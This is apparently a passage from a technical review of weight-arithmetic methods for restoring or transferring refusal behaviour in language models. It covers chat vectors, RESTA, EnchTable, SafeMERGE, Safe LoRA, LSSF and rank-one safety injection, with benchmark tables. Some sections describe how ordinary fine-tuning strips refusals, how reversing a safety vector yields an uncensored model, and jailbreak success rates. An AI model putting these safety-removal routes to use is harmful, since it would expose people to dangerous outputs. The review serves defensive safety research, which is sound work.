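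Leaving out the embeddings can also harm chat ability. Chat models use special tokens to mark where each speaker's turn begins and ends, and chat training changes the weights of those tokens too. Yamaguchi, Morishita and colleagues (2024), in *Adapting Chat Language Models Using Only Target Unlabeled Language Data*, adapted chat models directly to new languages, partly merged them with the original chat model and then copied the original special-token weights back in. Without this last step, Llama 3.1's score fell from 47% to 39% on an English instruction-following test and from 58% to 37% on grade-school mathematics.

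### An independent re-test

Yamaguchi and colleagues also compared their method with the chat vector, using Qwen2.5 and Llama 3.1 in seven languages, including Amharic, Burmese and Tamil. The chat vector beat their method by up to 6 points at favouring harmless sentences over toxic or hateful ones. On TruthfulQA, which tests whether a model repeats common misconceptions, the result depended on the model, and Llama 3.1 with the chat vector scored 11 points lower than the unmodified chat model. On English tasks, Llama 3.1 with the vector solved 33% of grade-school mathematics problems, against 58% with their method, and adding the vector improved on the adapted base model in only five of ten comparisons.

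This appears to conflict with the 2023 finding that the chat vector protects a model's English. In that experiment, a 7-billion-parameter Chinese model with the vector scored 7.04 on English questions, while a fine-tuned one without it scored 1.64. The two studies used different models, languages and tests, and Yamaguchi and colleagues trained only the vocabulary layers and the top and bottom two layers of each network. Huang and colleagues' other evidence that the vector preserves knowledge is weak, because it comes from a four-option multiple-choice exam on which all the models scored between 26% and 27%, close to chance.

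None of the safety tests in the re-test include harmful requests, so they don't show whether refusals transferred to these seven languages. Yamaguchi and colleagues also point out that nobody can calculate a chat vector unless the developer publishes both the base model and the chat model. They note that Microsoft withheld the base versions of Phi-3 and Phi-4 for safety reasons, and that the developers of several other models have released only chat versions.

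### Reuse in 2025 and 2026

*GIFT* (2026) groups the chat vector with RE-Adapt, which adds the same kind of difference to models specialised in a subject, and with ParamΔ, which transfers one between versions of Llama. *Enemray* (Ahmed, 2026) effectively reverses the method to build a model for Hassaniya, the variety of Arabic spoken in Mauritania, from Google's Gemma 4. Ahmed trained a low-rank adapter on the base model using Hassaniya text, then added it to the chat model with a coefficient of 0.7. A coefficient of 1 would give the same sum as Huang and colleagues' method. A coefficient below 1 weakens the new language training and keeps the full chat training, whereas halving the chat vector does the opposite. Ahmed also left the vocabulary and embeddings unchanged, so there was no mismatch to fix.

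That might make it a better way to keep refusals, but Ahmed didn't test this. Preserving the chat model's safety behaviour is one of the project's stated aims, but the evaluation covers translation, mathematics, knowledge, coding and the use of software tools. The finished model, which had also been fine-tuned further, kept 95.5% of the chat model's accuracy in mathematics, but its score on a coding test fell from 88.4% to 74.4%.

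Ichinose, Ma and colleagues (2026), in *Synthesizing Instruction-Tuning Datasets with Contrastive Decoding*, turned the chat vector into training text, much as UniDetox did with toxicity. They had a chat model write answers to about 250,000 instructions, but at each step picked the token v with the highest score

s(v) = log P(v; θ_chat) − log P(v; θ_base)

among the tokens that the chat model itself considered plausible. This favours words that chat training made more likely over words that the base model would have written anyway. If chat training changed the weights only a little, the score is approximately

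s(v) ≈ τ · ∇log P(v; θ_base)

where τ is the chat vector, so the method picks the tokens that a step in the direction of τ would make more likely. Training on the text should then move a model roughly along τ. It does, but only slightly more than training on the chat model's ordinary answers. For the 7-billion-parameter Olmo 3, the cosine similarity between the resulting change and the real chat vector was 0.149, compared with 0.132 for ordinary answers, where 1 would mean the same direction. The practical gain was clearer. Models trained on the new text won more comparisons on AlpacaEval, a test of instruction-following, for all nine pairs of teacher and student models, including pairs with different architectures. Ichinose and colleagues say that they did not consider whether the answers were harmful, and they leave safety alignment to future work. Whether refusals survive being turned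 into text is therefore unknown.

Oguchi, Wei and colleagues (2025) used the same subtraction to transfer reasoning in *Enhancing Japanese Large Language Models with Reasoning Vectors*. They subtracted a Qwen model from a version of it trained to reason at length, and added the difference to a Japanese model of the same architecture. On 30 problems from a hard American mathematics competition, the Japanese model went from 4 correct answers to 10 when the problems were translated into Japanese, and from 7 to 16 in English. The reasoning model itself got 9 in Japanese and 14 in English. But they counted a response as correct if the right number appeared anywhere in it, which favours models that write long answers full of numbers.

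Zbeeb, Hammoud and Ghanem (2025), in *Reasoning Vectors*, chose their pair more carefully. They took two versions of Qwen2.5 trained on the same mathematics problems, one by imitating worked solutions and the other with reinforcement learning as well, and subtracted the first from the second. Whatever both models had learned should largely cancel, leaving mostly what reinforcement learning added. Adding this vector to the 1.5-billion-parameter chat model raised its accuracy on grade-school mathematics from 45.1% to 47.7%, and subtracting it lowered accuracy to 33.4%. With an instruction to think step by step, the model with the vector reached 50.0%, but they don't report the unmodified model's score with the same instruction, and every figure comes from a single run. Still, the design addresses the bundle problem by subtracting two models that differ in little except the behaviour of interest.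 For refusal, the matching pair is an aligned model and its unaligned copy.

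## RESTA: the difference between an aligned model and its unaligned copy

Developers often fine-tune an aligned model on material unrelated to safety, such as programming exercises or medical questions, and end up with a model that refuses fewer harmful requests. RESTA (REstoring Safety through Task Arithmetic) tries to restore the refusals by adding a safety vector to the fine-tuned model. In *Language Models are Homer Simpson!*, Bhardwaj, Do and Poria (2024) calculated this vector as the difference in weights between an aligned model and a copy of it that no longer refuses. Other groups have since re-tested the method, with mixed results.

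### How ordinary fine-tuning erodes refusals

In *When Safety Routing Breaks*, Guo, Chen and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned aligned models on 100 harmless examples. The rate of unsafe answers rose from almost zero to as much as 85.7%. The same amount of fine-tuning cut accuracy on science questions by only about 10%.

One earlier explanation was that a few unusual examples in the harmless data conflict with the safety training. Guo and colleagues tried examples that conflicted strongly with it, examples that hardly did, and examples picked at random, and all three broke the refusals to a similar degree. They then measured the signals for refusing and complying at each layer of the network when it received a harmful request. In the fine-tuned model the signal for refusing still grew through the middle and late layers, but the signal for complying grew earlier and ended up stronger. This fits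 their findings that a few safety examples were enough to restore refusals, and that starting the model's answer with a refusal-like phrase cut the unsafe rate by 50% without changing any weights. If the model can still refuse but a stronger signal overrides the refusal, a fairly small correction to the weights might be enough to restore it.

How much safety a model loses varies a lot. *Safety Direction Adapter* (Han and Takahashi, 2026) compared eight public models from the Llama 3.2 1B family with the family's aligned model. The eight scored 4.9 points lower on safety on average, but they include the base model, which never had refusals, and one model whose maker had deliberately removed them. Of the other six, five lost between 1 and 14 points and one became 6 points safer. Four models from the Qwen3 1.7B family showed no average loss.

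### Why not use the chat vector?

Ideally, a safety vector would be an aligned model minus a version trained to follow instructions but given no safety training. Developers rarely produce that second checkpoint, because the usual training methods reward helpfulness and harmlessness together. The base model is available, but subtracting it gives the chat vector, which contains both instruction following and safety, so Bhardwaj and colleagues rejected it. Adding the chat vector to a model fine-tuned from a chat model would also apply the chat training twice.

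Instead they took the aligned model and trained the refusals out of a copy, leaving its general helpfulness mostly intact. The safety vector is then

δ_safe = θ_aligned − θ_unaligned

This is an estimate. Anything else that the copy gained or lost along with its refusals also ends up in the vector.

The chat vector is a better fit when the receiving model never had chat training. In *Combining Domain and Alignment Vectors Provides Better Knowledge-Safety Trade-offs in LLMs* (2025), Thakkar, Fournier and colleagues added Llama 3's whole chat vector to medical and finance models that had no chat training. The medical model then scored 99.7 on a safety benchmark and 61.3 on medical questions. Training the same model for safety instead gave 81.5 and 59.8 with an adapter, and 89.6 and 58.6 when all the weights could change. When the researchers repeated the addition with Qwen2.5 models, the coding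 model became safer and kept nearly all its skill, but the mathematics model got worse at both safety and mathematics. They suspect that mathematical reasoning is very sensitive to changes in the weights.

### The algebra

RESTA starts from the fine-tuned weights, which are the aligned weights plus whatever fine-tuning changed:

θ_ft = θ_aligned + δ_ft

Bhardwaj and colleagues assume that this change has two parts, a useful one that teaches the task and a harmful one that runs backwards along the safety vector:

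δ_ft = δ_task − λδ_safe

Here λ is the amount of safety that fine-tuning removed, and nobody chooses it or can observe it. Write θ_ideal for θ_aligned + δ_task, the model that would have learned the task and kept its refusals. Then

θ_ft = θ_ideal − λδ_safe

Adding back γ times the safety vector gives

θ_ft + γδ_safe = θ_ideal − (λ − γ)δ_safe

If γ equals λ, the last term is zero and the result is the ideal model. A smaller γ leaves some of the damage, and a larger γ moves the model past the ideal.

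In the two-weight example from the first section, the aligned model has the weights (0.50, −0.20) and the safety vector is (+0.20, −0.30). Suppose that learning mathematics would ideally move the weights to (0.54, −0.18), but fine-tuning also removes 0.4 of the safety vector, so the fine-tuned model has the weights (0.46, −0.06). Adding half the safety vector moves them to (0.56, −0.21), which overshoots the ideal by a tenth of the safety vector, (0.02, −0.03).

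We can always split δ_ft into two parts by subtracting a multiple of the safety vector and calling the remainder δ_task. RESTA depends on the assumption that this remainder gives a model that is both safe and good at the task. The assumption could fail if fine-tuning weakens refusals in some way that the safety vector doesn't capture, or if the safety vector shares features with the task.

### Dropping part of the change first

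Bhardwaj and colleagues also tested RESTA with an extra step called DARE (Drop And REscale), which Yu, Yu and colleagues (2023), in *Language Models are Super Mario*, had developed for merging models. DARE sets each entry of a weight difference to zero with probability p and multiplies the surviving entries by 1/(1 − p). An entry Δ therefore has the expected value

(1 − p) × Δ/(1 − p) + p × 0 = Δ

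Each layer mostly multiplies its inputs by weights and adds up the results, so its output stays the same on average. Each sum has thousands of terms, so the random errors partly cancel.

With DARE, Yu and colleagues dropped 90% of the changes that fine-tuning had made to a model's weights, and 99% in a 70-billion-parameter model, with little loss of ability. Without the rescaling, dropping even 30% or 40% made the models noticeably worse. The method also depends on the changes being small. Ordinary fine-tuning rarely moved a weight by more than 0.002, but continued pre-training moved weights by about 0.03, and DARE then failed. Dropping just 10% of the full weights, instead of the changes, ruined the model.

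RESTA applies DARE to the fine-tuning change before adding the safety vector. DARE drops some entries of that change and rescales the rest, in the hope that fewer entries will counteract safety and the vector will have more effect. But if DARE preserves what fine-tuning taught, it should also preserve the harm, and Bhardwaj and colleagues acknowledge that the rescaling may cancel any benefit. On one safety benchmark, DARE alone lowered the average unsafe rate only from 33.6% to 31.5% for models fine-tuned with adapters, and from 22.2% to 22.0% for fully fine-tuned ones.

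### What RESTA restored in Llama 2

The researchers fine-tuned the 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 Chat on five domains: general instructions in Chinese, Hindi and English, programming tasks, and school mathematics. They fine-tuned on each domain twice, once with low-rank adapters and once by changing all the weights, which gave ten models. They made one safety vector for each fine-tuning method and reused it across all five domains, always with γ = 0.5 and p = 0.3. They used GPT-4 to judge whether the answers were harmful and left out those it did not grade because of its content filter.

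RESTA lowered the unsafe rate, averaged over three existing safety benchmarks and the five domains, from 18.6% to 5.1% with adapters (6.2% without DARE) and from 9.2% to 1.5% with full fine-tuning, where DARE didn't help. The original Llama 2 Chat scored about 1.5% on each benchmark. The published averages for full fine-tuning are slightly too low, since the results for the separate domains average 10.9% before RESTA and 2.0% after it, but the improvement is about as large either way.

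The researchers also built a benchmark, CatQA, with 550 harmful questions in 11 categories based on OpenAI's and Meta's usage policies. CatQA isn't independent of the safety vector, so the other three benchmarks are a fairer test, but it was the hardest of the four. The table shows the adapter models' CatQA results using RESTA with DARE, along with their scores on a test of the skill they were fine-tuned for.

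| Fine-tuned on | Unsafe rate, fine-tuned | Unsafe rate, RESTA | Task score, Llama 2 Chat | Task score, fine-tuned | Task score, RESTA |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chinese | 36.0% | 12.7% | 61.4 | 65.0 | 63.0 |
| Hindi | 21.2% | 4.6% | 35.6 | 41.5 | 40.7 |
| English | 33.2% | 12.3% | 87.0 | 90.0 | 89.0 |
| Code | 46.4% | 20.2% | 11.6 | 15.9 | 15.2 |
| Mathematics | 31.1% | 11.2% | 22.7 | 26.4 | 25.5 |

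Llama 2 Chat had an unsafe rate of 2.2% on CatQA, so the repaired adapter models still gave unsafe answers several times as often as the model they came from. Full fine-tuning did less damage, and RESTA repaired more of it, lowering the average unsafe rate from 22.2% to 4.3%. It is a little surprising that adapters eroded refusals more, since Guo and colleagues found that adapters protect them. But in their work that protection weakened as the amount of fine-tuning data grew, and Bhardwaj and colleagues mostly used tens of thousands of examples.

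Bhardwaj and colleagues report that RESTA without DARE lowers the fine-tuned score by 2.41% for adapter models and 0.47% for fully fine-tuned models. The loss looks larger when compared with the gain from fine-tuning. The adapter models in the table kept about 70% of that gain on average, and the Chinese one kept less than half. Fully fine-tuned models kept practically all of it, and the mathematics model improved from 31.4 to 32.8. Many of these differences are too small to mean much. For example, the drop in the code score from 15.9 to 15.2 is one problem out of 164.

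RESTA was less effective in Vietnamese and Chinese. The Chinese and English adapter models gave unsafe answers to an average of 53.6% of the CatQA questions in Vietnamese and 55.1% in Chinese. RESTA reduced these rates to 27.4% and 37.8%, still well above Llama 2 Chat's 10.2% and 15.3%.

The researchers also varied γ for the Chinese model. Its task score stayed close to the original up to γ = 1, while its safety rose to the level of Llama 2 Chat. So for this model at least, γ could have been higher than 0.5. They didn't measure how often the repaired models refused harmless requests, which is the most obvious risk of raising γ.

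### Re-tests on other people's models

RESTA was originally tested on one model with one team's fine-tuning. This is typical of the field, according to Seth, Sadhu and colleagues (2026) in *SafeTune*, a library for comparing repair methods. They note that researchers usually test a repair on their own damaged model and choose their own judge to score it, so results from different papers are hard to compare.

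*EnchTable* (Wu, Li and colleagues, 2025) tested RESTA on models that other people had fine-tuned and published. Three were versions of Llama 3 8B fine-tuned for code, mathematics and medicine. The table gives the average unsafe rate on four safety benchmarks, judged by another language model, and the average task score, both on a scale from 0 to 1. The aligned Llama 3 8B had an unsafe rate of 0.030 on the same safety benchmarks.

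| | Code: unsafe rate / task score | Mathematics: unsafe rate / task score | Medicine: unsafe rate / task score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuned model | 0.802 / 0.674 | 0.471 / 0.597 | 0.083 / 0.737 |
| RESTA | 0.020 / 0.616 | 0.042 / 0.443 | 0.233 / 0.617 |
| EnchTable, attention layers | 0.029 / 0.632 | 0.009 / 0.578 | 0.003 / 0.701 |
| EnchTable, feed-forward layers | 0.019 / 0.644 | 0.006 / 0.596 | 0.002 / 0.738 |
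| EnchTable, both | 0.046 / 0.647 | 0.018 / 0.599 | 0.009 / 0.736 |

RESTA worked very well on code and mathematics, though it cost the mathematics model about a quarter of its score. On medicine it made the model less safe and also worse at medicine. The unsafe rate rose on three of the four safety benchmarks and fell on the fourth. (The four results for the fine-tuned medical model average 0.109, not the published 0.083, but RESTA more than doubled either figure.)

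Wu and colleagues blame task arithmetic in general, which they consider unstable and hard to transfer between domains. Another possible reason is that the medical model was already fairly safe. If fine-tuning had removed little safety, λ was small, and adding the standard amount of the safety vector would have pushed the model well past the ideal. According to the algebra, that should make the model refuse more, but it answered more harmful questions, so the algebra can't fully explain the result. The algebra also assumes that the fine-tuned model started out aligned, whereas EnchTable allows for models fine-tuned directly from a base model, which never had refusals to lose.

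EnchTable's own remedy changes both the vector and the way of adding it. To get a cleaner vector, Wu and colleagues create the unaligned copy inside a straight-line approximation of the network, the same idea that improved task vectors for image classifiers. They then adjust the vector's strength separately for each receiving model and each layer. For layer i,

θ_new,i = θ_ft,i + α e^(−sᵢ) δ_safe,i

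The factor α makes the safety vector's size proportional to the size of the fine-tuning change, so a lightly fine-tuned model gets a smaller correction. The score sᵢ measures how much the main directions of the safety vector overlap with those of the fine-tuning change in each layer. If they don't overlap, sᵢ is zero and the layer gets the full correction. The more they overlap, the smaller the correction, because adding the safety vector to those layers would harm task performance most.

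EnchTable combines a cleaner vector with an adjustment of its strength, and was tested on the code model with each part removed in turn. The unsafe rate stayed at 0.806 with the cleaner vector alone, was 0.637 with the adjustment applied to an ordinary vector, and was 0.029 with both parts. The two parts therefore depend on each other, but not every safety vector needs them, since RESTA has neither and reached 0.020 on the same model.

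Most of the difficulty seems to be in choosing the right strength for the vector. When Wu and colleagues increased the overall strength of their own vector, the code model's unsafe rate fell to a minimum and then rose again. RESTA cut a Qwen2.5 coding model's unsafe rate from 0.324 to 0.056, but it barely changed a Mistral model's, which went from 0.648 to 0.645 with no change in coding score. The unsafe rate of a Llama 3 model fine-tuned for code with an adapter went from 0.273 to 0.276. RESTA's vector was probably too small relative to the Mistral and Llama 3 models to have an effect. EnchTable lowered their unsafe rates to 0.150 and 0.051, respectively, though a rival method, Safe LoRA, lowered the Llama 3 model's further, to 0.027.

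EnchTable also resisted ten kinds of jailbreak, which are prompts written to get around refusals. Requests in slang or as role-play got unsafe answers less than 10% of the time. Requests that misrepresented their purpose still succeeded 25% to 45% of the time on the code and mathematics models, compared with around 60% for the aligned Llama 3.

### SafeMERGE: repairing only some layers

In *SafeMERGE*, Djuhera, Kadhe and colleagues (2025) limit the damage differently, by leaving most of the fine-tuned model as it is. They fine-tune with low-rank adapters and train a second adapter on examples of safe answers. They then compare each layer of the first adapter with the chat vector, the difference between the aligned model and its base. If the fine-tuning change in a layer points mostly along the chat vector, they keep it. Otherwise, they replace it with a weighted average of the two adapters.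 RESTA avoids the chat vector because it mixes safety with helpfulness, but *SafeMERGE* uses it only to choose which layers to change and gets the safety correction from the second adapter.

The experiments used four aligned models, each fine-tuned on school mathematics and on biomedical questions. The table gives task accuracy and the share of responses to direct harmful requests that a safety classifier from Meta judged unsafe.

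| Model and task | Original: accuracy / unsafe | Fine-tuned: accuracy / unsafe | RESTA: accuracy / unsafe | SafeMERGE: accuracy / unsafe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B, mathematics | 22.7% / 5.0% | 27.4% / 27.8% | 24.9% / 7.5% | 27.0% / 7.5% |
| Llama 2 7B, biomedicine | 55.2% / 5.0% | 72.6% / 12.5% | 57.1% / 5.8% | 72.2% / 8.1% |
| Llama 3.1 8B, mathematics | 73.8% / 11.3% | 78.2% / 28.3% | 74.2% / 11.9% | 78.5% / 8.8% |
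| Llama 3.1 8B, biomedicine | 74.4% / 11.3% | 78.8% / 23.5% | 75.7% / 10.3% | 79.0% / 9.1% |
| Qwen2 7B, mathematics | 58.4% / 18.2% | 70.1% / 25.3% | 60.7% / 18.8% | 72.9% / 8.2% |
| Qwen2 7B, biomedicine | 73.6% / 18.2% | 79.6% / 26.0% | 75.8% / 18.5% | 80.3% / 8.5% |
| Qwen2.5 7B, mathematics | 54.6% / 14.2% | 77.0% / 22.1% | 56.3% / 18.3% | 78.4% / 10.1% |
| Qwen2.5 7B, biomedicine | 73.2% / 14.2% | 78.8% / 20.2% | 74.2% / 15.7% | 79.5% / 11.1% |

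After RESTA, the models score close to the originals on both skill and safety in nearly every row. RESTA made the models safer largely by undoing the fine-tuning. For Llama 2, fine-tuning on biomedicine had added 17.4 points of accuracy, of which 1.9 remained after RESTA. On a second safety benchmark, RESTA raised the biomedical Qwen2 model's unsafe rate from 13.2% to 14.8%.

Bhardwaj and colleagues had found a much smaller loss of skill, also on Llama 2 7B Chat. Part of the disagreement may come from how Djuhera and colleagues rebuilt the method. They used substitutes for the original materials for the unaligned copy, which weren't available. They also tried DARE settings that kept 10% to 50% of the entries, where Bhardwaj and colleagues had kept 70%, and found that keeping fewer entries gave a worse trade-off. Both EnchTable and SafeMERGE come from researchers comparing RESTA with their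 own method, so neither group had much reason to look for RESTA's best settings.

They also tried a variant of RESTA that blends in the aligned model's full weights instead of adding a safety vector. It kept more skill than RESTA in all eight cases. It was less safe than RESTA for the Llama models and about as safe or slightly safer for the Qwen models. Its results depend on the aligned model being safe, and Djuhera and colleagues point out that not every instruction-tuned model is.

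SafeMERGE blended fewer than half of the 64 adapter layers in the Llama models and 34 of 56 in the Qwen models. Blending as few as eight layers made a large difference. The evaluation didn't include jailbreaks. The method also needs extra safety training once for each model family.

### The same vector with its sign reversed

Reversing the sign of a safety vector gives a safety-removing difference, so publishing the vector for a public aligned model amounts to publishing an uncensored model. People could also try the reversed vector on related models. *LSSF* (2026), a later repair method, trains an aligned model to be harmful, calls the resulting change the "inverse safety vector", and reverses its sign before using it for repair.

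Han and Takahashi warn about this risk in their own work. They extract a safety direction from an aligned model, using techniques that others mostly use to remove refusals, and package it as a small adapter that strengthens refusals. On the Llama 3.2 models, the adapter raised the average safety score by 8.5 points, more than fine-tuning had lowered it. One adapter works for a whole family of models, so a single published file could help many defenders, and also anyone who reverses it.

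RESTA, EnchTable and SafeMERGE all start with models that have lost some of their refusals and test whether those refusals can be restored. Their results don't show whether subtracting the same vector from a related model would remove refusals equally well. In EnchTable's tests, adding RESTA's vector made the medical model less safe and did almost nothing to the Mistral model, and EnchTable's own vector stopped helping beyond a certain strength. When the effect of adding a vector is this irregular, the effect of subtracting it isn't predictable from these results.

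Reversal might also be easier than restoration. *LSSF* describes removing safeguards as much easier than building them, and Guo and colleagues' models lost most of their refusals after 100 harmless examples. But Ilharco and colleagues found that subtraction works less well on behaviour that a model already shows strongly, and an aligned model refuses strongly. The task scores don't show which is easier, since a model that keeps its skills when half a safety vector is added could still lose them when the vector is subtracted.

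## Whether safety occupies its own directions in the weights

A safety vector may contain more than safety, and adding one with RESTA often made models somewhat worse at ordinary tasks. If refusal has its own directions in the weights, someone could isolate them, store them compactly, and add them to another model or subtract them with few side effects. But if refusal shares directions with general ability, every transfer will disturb that ability, and a compact version of the difference will be incomplete.

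Researchers usually look for safety directions in one weight matrix at a time. Singular value decomposition splits a matrix into a sum of rank-1 pieces, each with its own direction and a size called the singular value. The directions of any chosen pieces span a subspace. Projecting a weight change onto a subspace keeps the part inside it and discards the rest. For example, projecting (3, 4) onto the first axis gives (3, 0). Safety would be separable if projecting a weight change onto some subspace kept its effect on refusal but removed almost all of its effect on ability.

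### Filtering an adapter through the chat vector

Hsu, Lin and colleagues (2024), in *Safe LoRA*, assumed that such a subspace exists and used it to protect models during fine-tuning. They fine-tune an aligned model with a low-rank adapter, then compare the adapter's change ΔW in each layer with an "alignment matrix" V, which is the chat vector for that layer. The projection onto V's directions is

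Ĉ = V(VᵀV)⁻¹Vᵀ

If ΔW and its projection point in similar directions, they leave the layer alone. If the cosine similarity falls below a threshold, they replace ΔW with the projection. Because Ĉ takes about two seconds per layer to calculate, they mostly use a version that is 250 times faster:

C = VVᵀ / ‖V‖

where ‖V‖ is the square root of the sum of V's squared entries. The table shows results from *Safe LoRA* for Llama 2 7B Chat. The task score is GPT-4's rating out of 10, except for dialogue summaries, where it measures overlap with reference summaries. The percentage after it is the share of harmful requests that the model answered without a refusal phrase.

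| Fine-tuning data | Original model | Fine-tuned | Fine-tuned, then filtered |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful examples only | 6.31 / 3.0% | 4.54 / 95.8% | 6.34 / 3.0% |
| Dialogue summaries plus harmful examples | 34.0% / 3.0% | 50.7% / 45.5% | 49.8% / 8.8% |
| General instructions | 6.31 / 3.0% | 5.06 / 86.7% | 5.62 / 6.7% |

The most impressive result is in the middle row, where filtering about 11% of the adapter's layers restored most of the refusals and lost less than one of the 16.7 points gained in summarising. Llama 3 8B needed filtering in about 35% of its layers, and this only halved the share of harmful requests it answered, from 20.6% to 10.3%.

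In the first row, Hsu and colleagues filtered every layer, and the model ended up almost exactly where it started, as it would if the filter simply erased the adapter. The algebra makes this plausible. When V is square and has full rank, as it could well be for the attention matrices in Llama 2 7B, Ĉ is the identity matrix and changes nothing. But the faster version isn't a true projection, and it multiplies the part of ΔW along each of V's directions by σ²/‖V‖, where σ is that direction's singular value. Chat training changes the weights only slightly, so most of these multipliers are probably well below 1. Safe LoRA may therefore work partly by shrinking the adapter in a few layers, whether or not those layers' directions are related to safety.

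Hsu and colleagues also built V from an unaligned copy of the chat model instead of the base model, which should give a purer safety vector. The two versions of V led to extremely close harmfulness scores. Either both versions mostly capture safety, or the exact contents of V don't matter much.

### Keeping only part of the safety vector

*LSSF* starts from the same safety vector as RESTA and tries to discard whatever in it harms ability. The researchers give the aligned model 128 harmful requests with its own refusals, record each layer's outputs, and find the main directions of those outputs by singular value decomposition. They rank the directions by their share of the total variation,

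pᵢ = σᵢ² / Σσⱼ²

and keep the leading ones until these account for a chosen fraction η of the total entropy, −Σ pᵢ log pᵢ. A layer that spreads its safety information over many directions therefore keeps more of them. With P as the projection onto the directions they keep, the repaired model is

θ_new = θ_ft + αPδ_safe

They tested this on models fine-tuned for ordinary tasks with harmful examples mixed in. The table gives the task score, then the share of CatQA's harmful questions that the model refused, as judged by a safety classifier.

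| Model and task | Fine-tuned | RESTA | LSSF |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B, news topics | 0.86 / 12% | 0.69 / 72% | 0.85 / 100% |
| Llama 3.1 8B, question topics | 0.63 / 12% | 0.25 / 62% | 0.64 / 99% |
| Llama 3.1 8B, medical answers | 0.44 / 12% | 0.18 / 97% | 0.42 / 99% |
| Qwen2.5 7B, news topics | 0.91 / 19% | 0.92 / 92% | 0.92 / 93% |
| Qwen2.5 7B, question topics | 0.68 / 12% | 0.63 / 81% | 0.68 / 99% |
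| Qwen2.5 7B, medical answers | 0.44 / 15% | 0.34 / 95% | 0.42 / 95% |

The comparison is somewhat unfair to RESTA, because the researchers added the whole safety vector where Bhardwaj and colleagues had added half.

A second experiment is better evidence that safety is separable. The researchers trained Llama 3.1 8B to resist jailbreaks and calculated the change in its weights. The whole change raised refusals on one set of harmful requests from 87% to 98%, but it lowered the score on a set of hard reasoning tasks from 68.3 to 20.0 and the score for following instructions from 81.7 to 35.0. Adding only the projected part of the change to the original model gave the same 98%, with scores of 68.5 and 81.9, so the projection left out the part that harmed ability. But accuracy on a general knowledge exam stayed at 69% throughout, which suggests that the discarded part mostly affected how the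 model answered rather than what it knew.

Whether safety needs only a few directions is less clear. The refusal rate rose gradually with η and approached 100% only when η exceeded 0.8. With η at 0.9, two matrices in the same layer of Llama 3.1 differed by more than 30 percentage points in the share of directions they kept, so at least one kept over 30%. *LSSF* also offers a proof that the projection separates safety from damage to ability, but it assumes that the damaging part has no effect on safety, which is close to the point in dispute.

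Whether a weight change counts as "low-rank" depends on the measure. *Rank Measures of Fine-Tuning Updates Need a Noise Baseline* (2026) counted the singular values above 1% of the largest and found that a fine-tuning change had 97% of full rank, against 99.6% for pure noise. By stable rank, which gives large singular values more weight, the same change was 4.5 times below noise. A change can span nearly every direction and still have much of its size concentrated in a few.

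### Adding a single direction

The smallest edit comes from Abu Shairah, Hammoud and colleagues (2025), in *Turning the Spell Around*. Their method, Rank-One Safety Injection, doesn't subtract one model from another. It looks for safety in a model's activations, the numbers that pass between its layers as it reads a prompt. They run 50 pairs of harmful and harmless requests through the model, average the activations for each kind, and subtract the harmless average from the harmful one. Scaled to length 1, the result is a direction ŝ. They then change every matrix W that writes to the residual stream, the running total to which each layer adds its output:

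W_new = W + αŝw̄ᵀ

Here w̄ is the average of W's rows, and α sets the strength. The added matrix has rank 1 and pushes each layer's output along ŝ by an amount proportional to the average entry of that output.

Uncensored models refused far less often than aligned models, and Abu Shairah and colleagues expected to find little refusal signal in them. They therefore put instructions to refuse harmful requests before the prompts when extracting ŝ, and left those instructions out when testing the edited models. The table gives the share of CatQA questions that four uncensored models refused.

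| Uncensored model based on | Before | After injection | After injection, without the instructions during extraction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 1B | 23.5% | 46.0% | 18.4% |
| Qwen2.5 3B | 50.0% | 86.0% | 33.6% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 65.8% | 100.0% | 88.9% |
| Mistral 24B | 64.4% | 92.0% | 47.8% |

The models still answered at least 99.4% of harmless requests, and their scores on six tests of knowledge and reasoning changed by at most 1.3 points. This is strong evidence that one direction can affect refusal without affecting much else. But the model that reached 100% had refused two thirds of the questions to begin with, and it improved even without the extra instructions, so its uncensoring had probably left much of the refusal behaviour in place.

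The restored refusals also gave little protection against role-play jailbreaks, which succeeded against the Llama 3.1 model 90.3% of the time before the injection and 82.3% after it. The method did little to repair the effects of ordinary fine-tuning, too. Fine-tuning Llama 2 7B Chat on general instructions lowered its refusal rate from 99.8% to 82.7%, and injecting the direction afterward raised it only to 85.5%. Safe LoRA kept the rate at 95.5%, and injecting the direction before fine-tuning kept it at 98.6%.

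A direction from one model can work in another if their activations have the same width. Among the models that Abu Shairah and colleagues considered, only the 14- and 32-billion-parameter versions of Qwen2.5 had matching widths. On one set of jailbreaks, the smaller model's failure rate fell from 81.2% to 43.9% with its own direction and to 34.5% with the larger model's direction. The larger model did better with its own direction than with the smaller model's.

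### Four tests for a safety subspace

In *Safety Subspaces Are Not Linearly Distinct*, Ponkshe, Shah and colleagues (2025) argue that the directions with a strong effect on safety are the same ones that have a strong effect on everything else. They tested five Llama and Qwen models with 1 to 7 billion parameters and found the leading directions of each model's chat vector. For some of the models, they also trained the base model only on safe answers, then repeated the analysis on the difference between this "safety-tuned" model and the base.

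They first tested whether harmful training depends on those directions more than useful training does. They fine-tuned the aligned model on mathematics problems and, separately, on harmful answers. They then projected each weight change onto the leading directions of the chat vector, added the result back to the aligned model, and measured its mathematical performance or its harmfulness. As controls, they projected onto randomly chosen directions of the chat vector and onto directions from a random matrix. Here are the results for Llama 2 7B when they kept half the directions, with harmfulness on a scale from 1 to 5.

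| Llama 2 7B | Mathematics accuracy | Harmfulness |
|---|---|---|
| Aligned model | 0.20 | 1.74 |
| Leading half of the directions | 0.26 | 2.61 |
| Random half of the directions | 0.25 | 2.09 |
| Half the directions of a random matrix | 0.25 | 2.15 |
| Whole fine-tuning change | 0.30 | 3.41 |

All three projections kept about the same share of each change's size, but the chat vector's leading directions had more effect on both measures. Ponkshe and colleagues conclude that these directions amplify useful and harmful learning alike, though they seem to matter somewhat more for safety. The leading half of the directions kept 52% of the increase in harmfulness, compared with 21% and 25% for the controls. It kept 60% of the gain in mathematics, compared with 50% for both controls. Rounding makes the mathematics figures imprecise, but the pattern is similar in the Qwen2.5 models with 1.5 and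 3 billion parameters.

In the second test, Ponkshe and colleagues fine-tuned on a mixture of 80% mathematics and 20% harmful answers, then removed the leading directions from the change instead of keeping them. If harm had its own directions, harmfulness should have fallen faster than mathematics, but it didn't. With half the directions removed, Llama 2 7B's mathematics score fell from 0.30 to 0.25 and its harmfulness score from 3.08 to 2.15, and removing random directions did just as well. This also bears on Safe LoRA, since discarding any half of the fine-tuning change recovered a good deal of safety in this test.

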